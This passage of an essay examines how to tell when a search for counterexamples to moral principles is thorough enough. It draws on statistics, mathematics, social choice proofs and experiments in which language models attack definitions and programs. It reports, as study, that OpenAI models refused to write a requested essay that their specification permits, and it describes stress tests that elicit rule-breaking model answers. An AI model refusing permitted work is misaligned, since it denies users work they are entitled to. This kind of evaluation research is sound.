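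Rule D matches the whole bottom row, so the next search has to target the word "diverts". If a gunman is about to shoot five people, sending him after one person elsewhere also diverts a threat, but many judges would hesitate to allow it.

Athalye and colleagues ask designers to make claims specific enough to test, stating the accuracy, the size of change allowed and what the attacker knows. A comparable report on rule D would state that it agrees with the usual verdicts on three trolley cases and one hospital case, all of which its author knew beforehand. It would add that nobody has yet tested the rule on threats that come from people, victims who consent, or bystanders who have promised to protect the one person.

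## How much of the space of moral cases a search has covered

Four cases, three about trolleys and one about a hospital, are too few to establish a rule about killing one person to save five. Saying how many would be enough is much harder, because that depends on how many relevant moral cases, or kinds of case, there are. A search's coverage is the share of these it has examined, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the total.

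### Listing the features that might matter

One can always add more detail to a moral case. For example, a woman who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch might have a sick son or a better offer, or the friend might have travelled 200 miles to see her. Most further details, such as the colour of the restaurant's door, make no moral difference. To count cases, someone has to list the features that might matter and treat cases that match on all of them as the same kind.

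The three facts in the hospital's rule on bad news combine in only eight ways, but ten yes-or-no features of promises, such as whether the promiser was under threat and whether the person who received the promise is still alive, combine in 2^10, or 1,024. A language model can write a case for each combination in a few minutes, and the searcher can then truthfully report complete coverage of the list. But suppose everyone in those cases was sane, and sanity might matter. Adding it as an eleventh feature makes 2,048 kinds of case, and the search has covered half of them. That half contains none of the cases that refute Cephalus's definition. If the list had left out ten features instead of one, the search would have covered about 0.1% of the combinations.

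A list of features can also be too long. If half of them make no moral difference, the space looks far bigger than it is, and a thorough search seems to have covered little of it.

The searcher must also decide how much each kind of case should count. Promises about lunch far outnumber promises to the dying. A hospital that wants to know how often its rule will go wrong can reasonably give common cases more weight, but a philosopher who claims that a principle has no exceptions cannot, because one rare counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

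### A stress test with 300,000 scenarios

AI companies write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their language models should behave, and they use these documents in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for situations that such documents handle badly. Their search was unusually large, and they described it in enough detail for others to estimate its coverage. It went as follows:

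1. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in the everyday answers of Anthropic's Claude models. "Diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty" are two of them.
2. They drew 150,000 pairs of values at random. For each pair, a language model wrote a question from a user that an assistant could answer only by trading one value against the other.
3. A model then rewrote each question twice, so that the user leaned heavily towards one value or the other. After the researchers removed refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 questions remained, of which they judged about 300,000 to be distinct.
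4. Twelve models from four companies answered the questions. For each question, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it), and placed the twelve answers on it. The more widely the answers were spread, the more the models disagreed.

In one question, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve the company's computing costs. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

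Models can disagree without any fault in the specification, so Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one then public. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. The researchers were most interested in questions on which all five models broke the rules, since such questions may have no answer that the rules allow. All five broke the rules in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

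Some of these failures came from conflicting principles. Under the specification, models must assume users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous help. If someone asks for information that could serve either research or an attack, answering breaks the second instruction and refusing breaks the first. Once the judges accept that both responses break an instruction, nobody can maintain that both instructions hold without exception.

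A search that looks only where models disagree can miss problems they share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as violations of the specification.

The judges were a larger source of uncertainty. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. One flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, while the other two flagged 36% and 37%. If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7%. Changing the rule for counting votes can therefore increase the number of failures found in the same cases about fivefold.

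### How much of the space the stress test reached

A list of 3,307 values contains 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 pairs, and the 150,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues sampled are 2.7% of them. They did not deliberately sample any three-way conflicts. There are about six billion possible combinations of three values, so 150,000 samples would have covered about one in 40,000. The researchers note that most scenarios involve more values than the two that prompted them, so some three-way conflicts probably got in by accident, but nobody chose or counted them.

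A search that tests values only in pairs can miss counterexamples that arise when three values conflict. Suppose someone ranks honesty above kindness and also above loyalty, and everyone accepts her verdicts when only two of the three conflict. Then a dying man asks her whether his brother, who is her friend, ever stole from him. The honest answer would be both cruel and disloyal. Kindness and loyalty together might outweigh honesty even though neither does alone.

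On the other hand, 2.7% may be too pessimistic, because many of the 3,307 values must overlap. For another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues used a coarser version of the list with 26 categories. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a list of just 16 values, which other researchers had drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The length of the list determines how good a search of 150,000 pairs looks:

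| Values on the list | Possible pairs | Average number of samples per pair | Possible three-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,307 | 5,466,471 | 0.03 | About 6 billion |
| 26 | 325 | About 460 | 2,600 |
| 16 | 120 | 1,250 | 560 |

The search missed nearly everything on the longest list, but on each of the other lists it covered every pair hundreds of times. None of these results gives the real coverage, because a category can be broad enough to hide the distinction that matters or fine enough to separate values that hardly differ.

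Even testing a case for every pair of values would leave most of the space unexplored, because naming two values does not settle which should win. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of abstract values, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were one of these two. The right choice surely does depend on the situation. Honesty may reasonably give way to kindness when the subject is a haircut, but not when it is a tumour.

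The sample also had gaps that a percentage does not show. The list came from Claude's conversations, so it leaves out any value that Claude seldom expresses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real biological and chemical risks are under-represented because the models that wrote the questions refused many requests on dangerous subjects. Cases involving those risks would be the most useful for testing a principle about when to withhold dangerous information.

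The scenarios were also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers publish two questions that are about as similar as they could be and still count as distinct. In both, a parent of two young children has an offer to run a new company for 70 to 80 hours a week, and fears being absent from their childhood, as the parent's own father was from his child's. These are nearly the same case for a principle about duties to one's children.

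### Estimating what a search has missed

Doctors, ecologists and software engineers have methods for drawing conclusions about things they have not yet seen. Four of these methods suit a search for moral counterexamples, but each depends on an assumption that such a search easily violates.

#### The rule of three

Surgeons sometimes report that a new operation has caused no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that the true rate may still be well above zero. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. For example, if 1% of operations go wrong, the probability that 300 in a row go well is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A higher rate would make that even less likely, so 1%, or 3/300, is roughly the upper limit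 after 300 operations without a complication.

Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 promises at random from a large collection of real ones, and the judges find none that the person should have broken. The rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such promises. That is useful to someone who wants a guide for everyday life, but the principle that one must always keep a promise is true only if the rate is exactly zero.

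The limit also holds only for that mix of promises. If one promise in 10,000 is to a dying person, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no such promise, so the principle could be wrong about every deathbed promise without the sample showing it. Cases that a searcher invents are not a random sample of ordinary life, so the rule can't be used on them to estimate how often a principle fails in practice.

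This limit is also used in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see no harmful effects reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, if moral judges recognise only half of the genuine counterexamples put to them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

#### Good-Turing estimation

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. They divided the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects this method with their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

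Suppose critics have produced 500 accepted counterexamples to earlier drafts of a principle, and 20 of them are the only examples of their kinds. Each of those 20 is of a kind not found among the other 499, so we can estimate that about 4% (20/500) of further counterexamples will be of new kinds. We cannot infer from this estimate how many kinds remain unseen, because that 4% could come from a single fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones.

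Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to software testing, which he compared to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. In fuzzing, each random input makes the program behave in some way, just as each captured insect belongs to some species. Since every input can be classified by the behavior it causes, the method is useful even when the tester has found no faults. Someone testing a moral principle can likewise sort all the cases by kind, not just the counterexamples. If 30 kinds appear exactly once among 10,000 cases that the principle handled correctly, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 0.3%. The chance that it is a counterexample of a new kind can't be higher than that, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about errors in programs.

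But a counterexample can also belong to a familiar kind of case, as the mad lender belongs among the owners of borrowed things. And such an estimate describes only what the same search would find if continued. If a search includes no deathbed cases, new kinds can almost stop appearing without the estimate reflecting that gap.

The method assumes that the search draws its cases in the same way throughout, but good searchers change how they draw cases as they learn. When a testing tool finds an input that does something unusual, it makes small changes to that input and tries again, so it becomes more likely to hit a given fault over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such tools. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop when reaching the intended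 level of safety would take orders of magnitude more testing. A philosopher who keeps varying her most promising case searches the same way.

The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which a rarely used branch leads through about a thousand steps. The first time a test enters that branch, a thousand steps appear once, and the estimate after 100 tests rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They avoid the problem by counting the tests that contain something seen only once. There are three such tests, so the estimate becomes 0.03. Moral cases raise the same difficulty, since a story about a forged will may introduce six unfamiliar features together but should count as only one novelty.

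#### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The same calculation works when two people search separately for kinds of exception to a principle. Suppose the first finds 30 kinds, the second finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The second searcher found 24 of the first one's 30, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the kinds there are, there are 50 in total. Together they found 30 + 40 − 24 = 46, which would leave four unfound.

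The estimate is sensitive to chance. With 21 kinds in common, the same calculation would give 57 kinds in total, eight of them unseen, and with 27 in common it would give 44, one of them unseen.

It also assumes that a kind found by one searcher is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Similar searchers find the same kinds, which makes the estimated total too low, and the calculation leaves out any kind that neither could find. Very different searchers make the estimate too high. If a nurse and a lawyer have only six kinds in common, the formula gives 200, mostly because they drew on different parts of life. A high total from different searchers may therefore overstate how many kinds remain unfound, and a low total from similar ones is weak evidence that few remain.

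#### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are also informative, though the other methods count each case only as a failure or a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a language model was to give a forbidden answer to each of several hundred questions, including those where it almost never did. They then examined how fast the ten highest probabilities rose as the number of questions grew. The rise followed a regular curve, which they extended to much larger numbers of questions.

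A rough version of their method would work on moral cases if many judges assessed each one. Suppose a searcher tries 1,000 cases and finds none in which most judges reject the principle's verdict. In the worst case, 20% reject it, and in each of the worst 1% of cases at least 10% do. Under Jones and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the worst share shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of cases grows tenfold. Here it goes from −2.30 (for 10%) to −1.61 (for 20%), a factor of 0.70. If that continues, about 32% of judges will reject the verdict in the worst of 10,000 cases, 46% in the worst of 100,000 and 58% in the worst of a million. A search of a million cases would then be expected to find at least one in which most judges reject the verdict, even though the search of 1,000 found none.

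When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth, which is a wide margin. Their forecasts also rest on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can distort them.

The forecast assumes that the later cases come from the same source as the first ones. The researchers did not test cases where this is false, and they point out that real attackers change their questions in response to the model. If all 1,000 moral cases are about promises between friends, the curve predicts how judges would react to the strangest of a million such promises, but not how they would react to a new kind of case, such as a promise to the dead.

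*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to save effort. It estimates how often a safe model gives a harmful answer to a particular question by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, this method can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A moral searcher can likewise make threats far more common in the test cases than they are in real life, then scale the result down. If 100 of 500 promises made under threat turn out to be exceptions, and one promise in 1,000 is made under threat, the principle fails because of threats in about 0.02% of all promises. This helps only with features that the searcher already suspects.

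Anyone using these estimates also has to decide whether it is worse for them to be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can miss real failures, while one that is too high wastes effort on false alarms, and proposes a scoring method that can penalise the two errors differently. An underestimate is a greater risk for a hospital that adopts a rule on deceiving patients than for a philosopher who has published the same rule in a journal.

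### Long runs of success in mathematics

Mathematicians have a cleaner record of claims that survived many cases and then failed, because nobody disputes the verdict on a sum. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that one needs at least three cubes to add up to a cube, at least four fourth powers to add up to a fourth power, and so on for higher powers. The conjecture stood for 197 years. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search and found four fifth powers that add up to a fifth:

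27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

None of these numbers is large, but there are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers no greater than 143, and only this choice works. Someone who checked a million of them at random would have had about a 5% chance of finding it. After a million failures, they could have used the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that the rate of counterexamples was below three in a million, even though the conjecture was false.

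George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 survived far more cases. It concerns how many prime factors a whole number has, counting repeats, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) has three and 10 (2 × 5) has two. Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. This is true for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256, but it fails at 906,150,257 and at most limits over the next 300,000 or so.

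Those 906 million successes were not a random sample, because the checks went in order from the smallest numbers up and the failures cluster among larger numbers. Treating them as a random sample would have put the failure rate below about three in a billion. A searcher who begins with everyday moral cases and works outwards is also going in order, so adding more everyday cases is like checking more small numbers.

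In 1958 Brian Haselgrove refuted Pólya's conjecture by studying the formula that governs the running count. He proved that the conjecture fails somewhere without finding a number where it fails, and other mathematicians found actual examples later. A critic of a moral principle can do something similar by asking what the principle depends on and when that would be absent. Socrates could have reached the mad lender this way, without trying a thousand sane ones.

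Software testers have also found that more effort does not always bring more coverage. Böhme reports that Google was running about 10 trillion test inputs a day on more than 50 programs, giving each program roughly equal time. Some of the tests found nothing more after a few hours, while others were still making progress days later.

### Where a search can be complete

People have covered every case in one part of ethics. Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences into a group decision, and its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem, concerns three principles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. How the group ranks two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter should dictate the result. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining complete rankings satisfies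 all three principles.

Tang and Lin proved the theorem again in 2009, partly by computer. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) explains how. With two voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations. A voting method assigns one of six group rankings to each combination, so there are 6^36, or about 10^28, possible methods. No computer could list them all, but a program can discard a whole family of methods at once when they all break a principle. The program found in less than a second that only two methods satisfy the first two principles, and in both one voter dictates the result.

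The computer settled only the smallest case, two voters and three options. Tang and Lin proved by hand that if a satisfactory method existed for any larger number of voters or options, one would exist for that case too. Since none does, the theorem holds for every larger finite number. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a review of this work, remarks that some ordinary proofs give more insight, but exhaustive search and induction together cover every case.

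Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, extended the approach to about a million combinations of 20 principles. Their subject was how to rank sets of possible outcomes. A doctor may know, for instance, that a treatment will have one of three results without knowing how likely each is. Two of the principles seem almost beyond dispute:

- **Dominance.** A set gets better if you add an outcome better than everything in it, and worse if you add an outcome worse than everything in it.
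- **Independence.** If one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the order.

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that these conflict as soon as there are six outcomes, numbered here from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

1. Any set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst outcomes. Take {1, 2, 3}. By dominance, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so by independence, adding 1 to both leaves {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. Also by dominance, {1, 2} is worse than {1}, so adding 3 to both leaves {1, 2, 3} no better than {1, 3}. Larger sets work the same way.
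2. Suppose {3} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. By step 1, we can fill in the outcomes in between, so {3, 4, 5, 6} would be at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But dominance says that adding 2 is an improvement. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}.
3. By dominance, {3} is better than {4}, so {2, 5} is better than {4} too. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in again, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But dominance says that adding 5 makes things worse, so the two principles contradict each other.

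With five outcomes or fewer, some rankings satisfy both principles, so someone could examine every possible situation of that size with perfect judgment and never learn that the principles conflict.

Geist and Endriss found 84 sets of principles that conflict in situations with up to eight outcomes. They also proved that, for principles of a certain logical form, a conflict at one number of outcomes persists at every larger number. Roughly, this is because any satisfactory ranking of seven outcomes would contain a satisfactory ranking of six of them. But a set of principles that is consistent up to eight outcomes might still conflict at nine, so even here the exhaustive search gives a general proof only when it finds a conflict. One of the 84 sets consists of four principles that economists claimed in 2000 were consistent. Another researcher corrected the mistake in 2003 without showing that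 the four conflict.

Other conflicts appear only in larger cases. It seems that a candidate who beats every rival one to one should win, and that nobody should do better by staying at home than by voting. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that no voting method guarantees both with four or more candidates and twelve or more voters, though some method does with four candidates and eleven voters. As cases grow, checking them all soon becomes impossible. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) concerns a conflict that needs at least eleven voters, too many for a simple exhaustive check. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) describes a way around a similar obstacle for voting methods that use chance. The researchers searched for a small set of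 cases that was enough to produce the conflict, then had a second program verify the proof.

All these searches can be complete because the theory fixes in advance what a case contains. A voter in Arrow's theorem has a ranking of the options and nothing else. The theorem cannot represent that she is a child, has taken a bribe or is voting on whether to expel her neighbour, although any of these might change what the group ought to do. For most moral principles, nobody has an induction like Tang and Lin's. Such an induction would guarantee, for example, that if a principle about lying fails in some complicated case, it also fails in a simple one.

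## Experiments in which language models search for counterexamples

Since most moral principles have no such induction, the value of a failed search depends on the detection rate d, the chance that the search would have found a flaw if one existed. For human critics, we mostly have to guess d. Constant attacked Kant's rule on lying once, and nobody can test him on fifty other rules to see how often he succeeds. Researchers can run this kind of test on a language model, and several groups have.

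### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, named their experiment after a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first tries to repair the definition. Drucker wrote simple starting definitions of 20 concepts, including friend ("A person you like who also likes you"), lie, consent and cheat. One copy of a model then proposed a realistic counterexample to each definition. Another copy revised the definition, under instructions not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The process then repeated with the revised definition.

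In the larger part of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took the steps in random order. Each concept had six runs of 50 rounds, for 6,000 rounds in all. In the smaller part, Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides in six runs of ten rounds for each concept, or 1,200 rounds in all. Opus also judged all of its own attacks and a sample of 1,800 attacks from the larger part. It counted an attack as valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case.

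| | Mixed models, 50 rounds | Opus 4.5 alone, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attacks in the first round | 48% | 69% |
| Valid attacks at the end | 9% | 17–30% (rounds six to ten) |
| Valid attacks overall | 21% | 36% |

Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions for conciseness and accuracy on five-point scales. The conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7, while the accuracy rating rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The later definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases. Showing the models every earlier attack and repair made almost no difference to how many valid attacks they found.

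Although 91% of the attacks failed by the end, the accuracy ratings suggest that the definitions were about as faulty after fifty rounds as after two, and that the models had run out of good counterexamples. If so, a search can stop finding new counterexamples because of the searcher's limits. A moral principle put through the same loop might likewise be no better than its round-two version, even if the objections had nearly stopped.

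### Why the attacks dried up

That reading depends heavily on the accuracy ratings, which came from the same model that judged the attacks. The five-point scale is also coarse, so a definition might well get the same rating even if it handles two additional rare cases and therefore has fewer counterexamples. Some of the fall in valid attacks may therefore reflect real improvement in the definitions.

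Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that no group of people played the same game. Five philosophers might also run out of ideas after ten rounds on friendship, in which case the limit would lie in the method or the concept. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have produced better analyses by working over long periods, but they did not test what philosophers can do in an afternoon.

Drucker and Mahowald also had a model identify the separate requirements in each definition that Opus produced, which gives evidence that does not depend on the accuracy ratings. The requirement that an expert must understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in each run of ten rounds. A definition that includes this requirement and one that omits it will usually classify somebody differently, such as a mechanic who can fix any engine but can't explain how engines work. At least one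 of the two definitions is wrong, so Opus was still producing flawed definitions while most of its attacks were failing.

Valid attacks also never stopped completely. If every definition still had a flaw in the last round, the detection rate was the 9% of attacks that were valid. Ten attacks on a flawed definition would then all fail 39% of the time (0.91^10), and the Bayes factor for ten failures would be only 2.6. If some definitions had become flawless, the rate for the others would be higher than 9%. But Opus accepted roughly twice as many cases as people did, so the true rate may be closer to 5%, which would lower the factor to 1.7.

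So the searcher's limit probably explains much of the fall, but the experiment cannot show how much. A good test would be to give the 95-word definitions to philosophers who had not seen them and count how many they refuted by counterexample in an hour.

The repairing model revised the definition after every attack, valid or not. In the mixed runs about four attacks in five were invalid, so most of the repairs dealt with problems that did not exist, which may be one reason the definitions grew without improving. Anyone revising a moral principle should avoid this. A rule against lying could have the same problem if its defenders added a clause for every objection.

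### How people and the model judged the attacks

To check Opus as a judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy each rated 60 of its attacks without knowing which round each attack came from. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. All five accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. Opus also offered children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game. Four of the five people said it wasn't one, but Opus, as judge, accepted the case and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in support.

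Five people each rated 60 attacks, giving 300 judgments, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those cases, Opus accepted an attack that the person had rejected. Opus accepted the attack in 88% of the judgments where the person accepted it and in 47% of those where the person rejected it.

A judge like this seldom dismisses a good case, which helps keep false principles from surviving. But hardly any true principle would survive it either. If the people were right about which cases were bad, and a true principle faced ten bad cases, Opus would reject all ten less than once in 500 tries. Opus may have been lenient because it wrote all 60 attacks itself, much as Kim and colleagues' graders were lenient towards wrong answers they had also given.

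The human judges did not agree closely with each other. Each pair gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the attacks, but two people who both reject most attacks will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning complete agreement. The pair with 78% agreement would have agreed on about 67% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Across the ten pairs, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Many statisticians would call that slight to fair, though Drucker and Mahowald call it fair to moderate. Kappa between Opus and the majority of the human judges was 0.42.

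One proposed counterexample shows why trained people disagree. The definition was that to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong. In the case, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five accepted this as a counterexample. The fourth thought the mother was accusing the child, as the definition implied. The fifth said the definition was ambiguous, because it might require that the act really was wrong or only that the speaker says so.

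The experiment tested definitions of concepts, and a definition of lying identifies which statements are lies without settling whether any of them is wrong. It is therefore only indirect evidence about moral principles, which could be easier or harder to refute than definitions. A definition can fail by including too much or by leaving something out, whereas the principle that lying is always wrong fails only if some lie is permissible, so a searcher has fewer ways to refute it. But people may agree more readily that one may lie to a murderer than that a remark about milk is an accusation. Results also varied considerably by concept. Opus's attacks succeeded 55% of the time against its definitions of neighbour and 15% of the time against those of cheat, and the ranking of concepts was fairly stable from run to run.

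### Searching for flaws that are known to exist

When an attack failed in the Counterexample Game, nobody could tell whether the searcher had missed a flaw or there was none to find. A positive control, like the flaws planted in the image classifier, reduces this doubt. If a blood test misses a virus in a sample known to contain it, its negative results for patients can't be trusted. Similarly, a team can run its search on claims already known to be false and count how many it refutes.

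On the programming contest website Codeforces, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input on which it gives the wrong answer. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could do this for 324 programs from the site that were known to be wrong. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 8.9% of them, although its contest rating implied that it could write correct programs for nearly half of the same problems. Showing it a correct program raised its success rate only to 9.3%, so ignorance of the right answer was evidently not the main obstacle.

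Later figures are much higher. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave models one attempt at each wrong program, and the best model broke 43.8%. Two expert contestants who did the same task for 20 of the problems broke 93.3%. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its targets, which had all passed one set of tests and failed a stricter one. The model could run the programs and correct its attempts.

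These percentages are detection rates, so each can be used directly to calculate the Bayes factor. The last column shows how many independent failed searches would produce a factor of 20.

| Searcher | Detection rate | Factor from one failed search | Failures needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, in Sinha and colleagues | 8.9% | 1.1 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B, in Yang and colleagues | 43.8% | 1.8 | 6 |
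| DeepSeek V3.2, in Shi and colleagues | 64.8% | 2.8 | 3 |
| Human experts, in Yang and colleagues | 93.3% | 15 | 2 |

The rise from 8.9% to 64.8% partly reflects progress and partly a difference in the tests. Sinha and colleagues deliberately favoured hard targets, which were programs that a rival broke only after they had passed every test the contest organisers had written. On those, o3-mini and another strong model succeeded only about 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues included many easy mistakes, and their best model found 53% of the easy ones and 33% of the hard ones. A detection rate therefore depends on both the searcher and the kind of flaw, and a control made of easy flaws will overstate how well the searcher finds harder ones.

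The rate also depends on how the searcher is run. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs with step-by-step reasoning and 23.8% without it. A team that measured d with reasoning on and then tested a moral principle with reasoning off would overstate d by a factor of nearly three.

A specialized searcher can be valuable even if it barely changes the average success rate. Shi and colleagues included a tool that attacks only hashing, a mathematical shortcut that about 0.4% of the programs used in a breakable form. The tool broke all of those programs, but removing it lowered the overall success rate only from 51.4% to 51.0% (with GPT-5-Mini as the model). Similarly, a searcher who knows only what happens on cancer wards might add almost nothing to d and still remove part of the shared blind spot.

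Software studies also give some idea of how models miss counterexamples. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) classifies the mistakes 14 models made when judging whether programs were faulty. When a model overlooked a fault, the most common reason, at 44%, was that it had not considered the specific input that triggers it. The models tended to trace what happens when a program runs normally. Cephalus similarly thought of ordinary lenders and overlooked the lender who has gone mad.

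In mathematics, too, a computer can confirm the flaw. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a counterexample to a false conjecture and a second writes a formal proof that it works. Ethics has no equivalent of this formal check, so a control experiment in ethics has to use principles that people already agree are false.

### Building a control for ethics

History supplies some principles that a famous case refutes. Cephalus's definition of justice is one. Another is the rule that killing one person to save five is wrong if and only if the harm is the means of saving them, which fails on Foot's hospital gas. A research team could use such principles as follows:

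1. Collect several dozen, and write down for each the case that refutes it and who accepts that verdict.
2. Mix them with the principle under test, so that neither the searchers nor the judges know which are the controls.
3. Run exactly the search planned for the real principle, with the same models, settings, number of attempts and judges.
4. Count a control as caught if the judges accept any genuine counterexample, even one that nobody has published.
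5. Add some principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as that killing from curiosity is wrong, and count how many the search "refutes".

The fourth step needs an independent check because an invalid case can appear to refute a principle that happens to be false. Shi and colleagues found this problem when testing programs. When they tightened the rules on which inputs were legal, the share of wrong programs that the tests caught fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few programs had been failing only on invalid inputs.

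They also tested their judging tools before starting the search, an easy step to copy. A model tried to sneak illegal inputs past the tool that checks them, then tried legal but odd inputs to see whether it would wrongly reject them. Moral judges could be tested in the same two ways. One test would be a case that sounds damaging but falls outside the principle's scope, such as an actor's false statements on stage offered against a rule on lying. The other would be a genuine counterexample presented unattractively, such as a permissible lie told by an unpleasant person.

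### Counterexamples the models have already read

Every large model has been trained on the famous counterexamples, so one that answers Cephalus's definition of justice with the case of returning a weapon to a mad friend may only be recalling Plato. Sinha and colleagues could avoid this problem more easily, because Codeforces does not publish the full inputs that broke most programs, and they planned to keep adding programs from new contests. The Counterexample Game may also have been affected by what models saw in training. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may define lying, consent and knowledge fairly well from the start because philosophers have written so much about them.

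The simplest way to reduce the effect of memory is to reword the known cases. Cephalus's definition can become a rule that a car-park attendant must always hand back the keys to the driver who left them, and the mad friend becomes a drunk driver. If a model finds the counterexample in 95% of the famous versions and 60% of the disguised ones, memory accounted for much of its success on the famous versions. Even the 60% may overstate its ability to find new counterexamples, because a model can recognise the pattern under the new details. This matters a great deal if philosophers have already tried all the familiar kinds of counterexample, but less if the principle under test is likely to fail in a familiar way.

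A better remedy is to invent flawed principles and keep them private. For example, the rule that one may always repeat what somebody has said in public sounds reasonable, but it would let a man's enemies publish a cruel remark he made in the playground when he was nine. Whoever writes such a rule would first ask several people whether they accept the counterexample, and discard the rule if they don't.

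Two of the filters that Sinha and colleagues applied to programs would also improve an invented set of moral rules. First, they had a model write random inputs for each problem without seeing the wrong program, and they dropped the 58 programs that these inputs broke. For moral rules, a model could write stock hard cases on a topic (a threat, a dying patient, an emergency) without seeing the rule, and any rule that a stock case refutes would be dropped. Second, they removed 21 programs in which somebody had deliberately planted an error that only one unlikely number would trigger. A moral rule with an arbitrary clause, such as "unless his surname begins with Q", is also a poor test, because the searcher finds the flaw just by reading the clause.

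Invented flaws are still biased toward those their inventors could think of, and they may be easier to find than real ones, as planted flaws seem to have been in image classifiers. Philosophers could attack the same invented rules, which would help to show how hard the flaws are to find, as the two experts did for programs. If the philosophers catch 95% of the flaws and the model catches 40%, the rules are a fair test and the model is weak. If both catch nearly all of them, the rules are probably too easy to show much.

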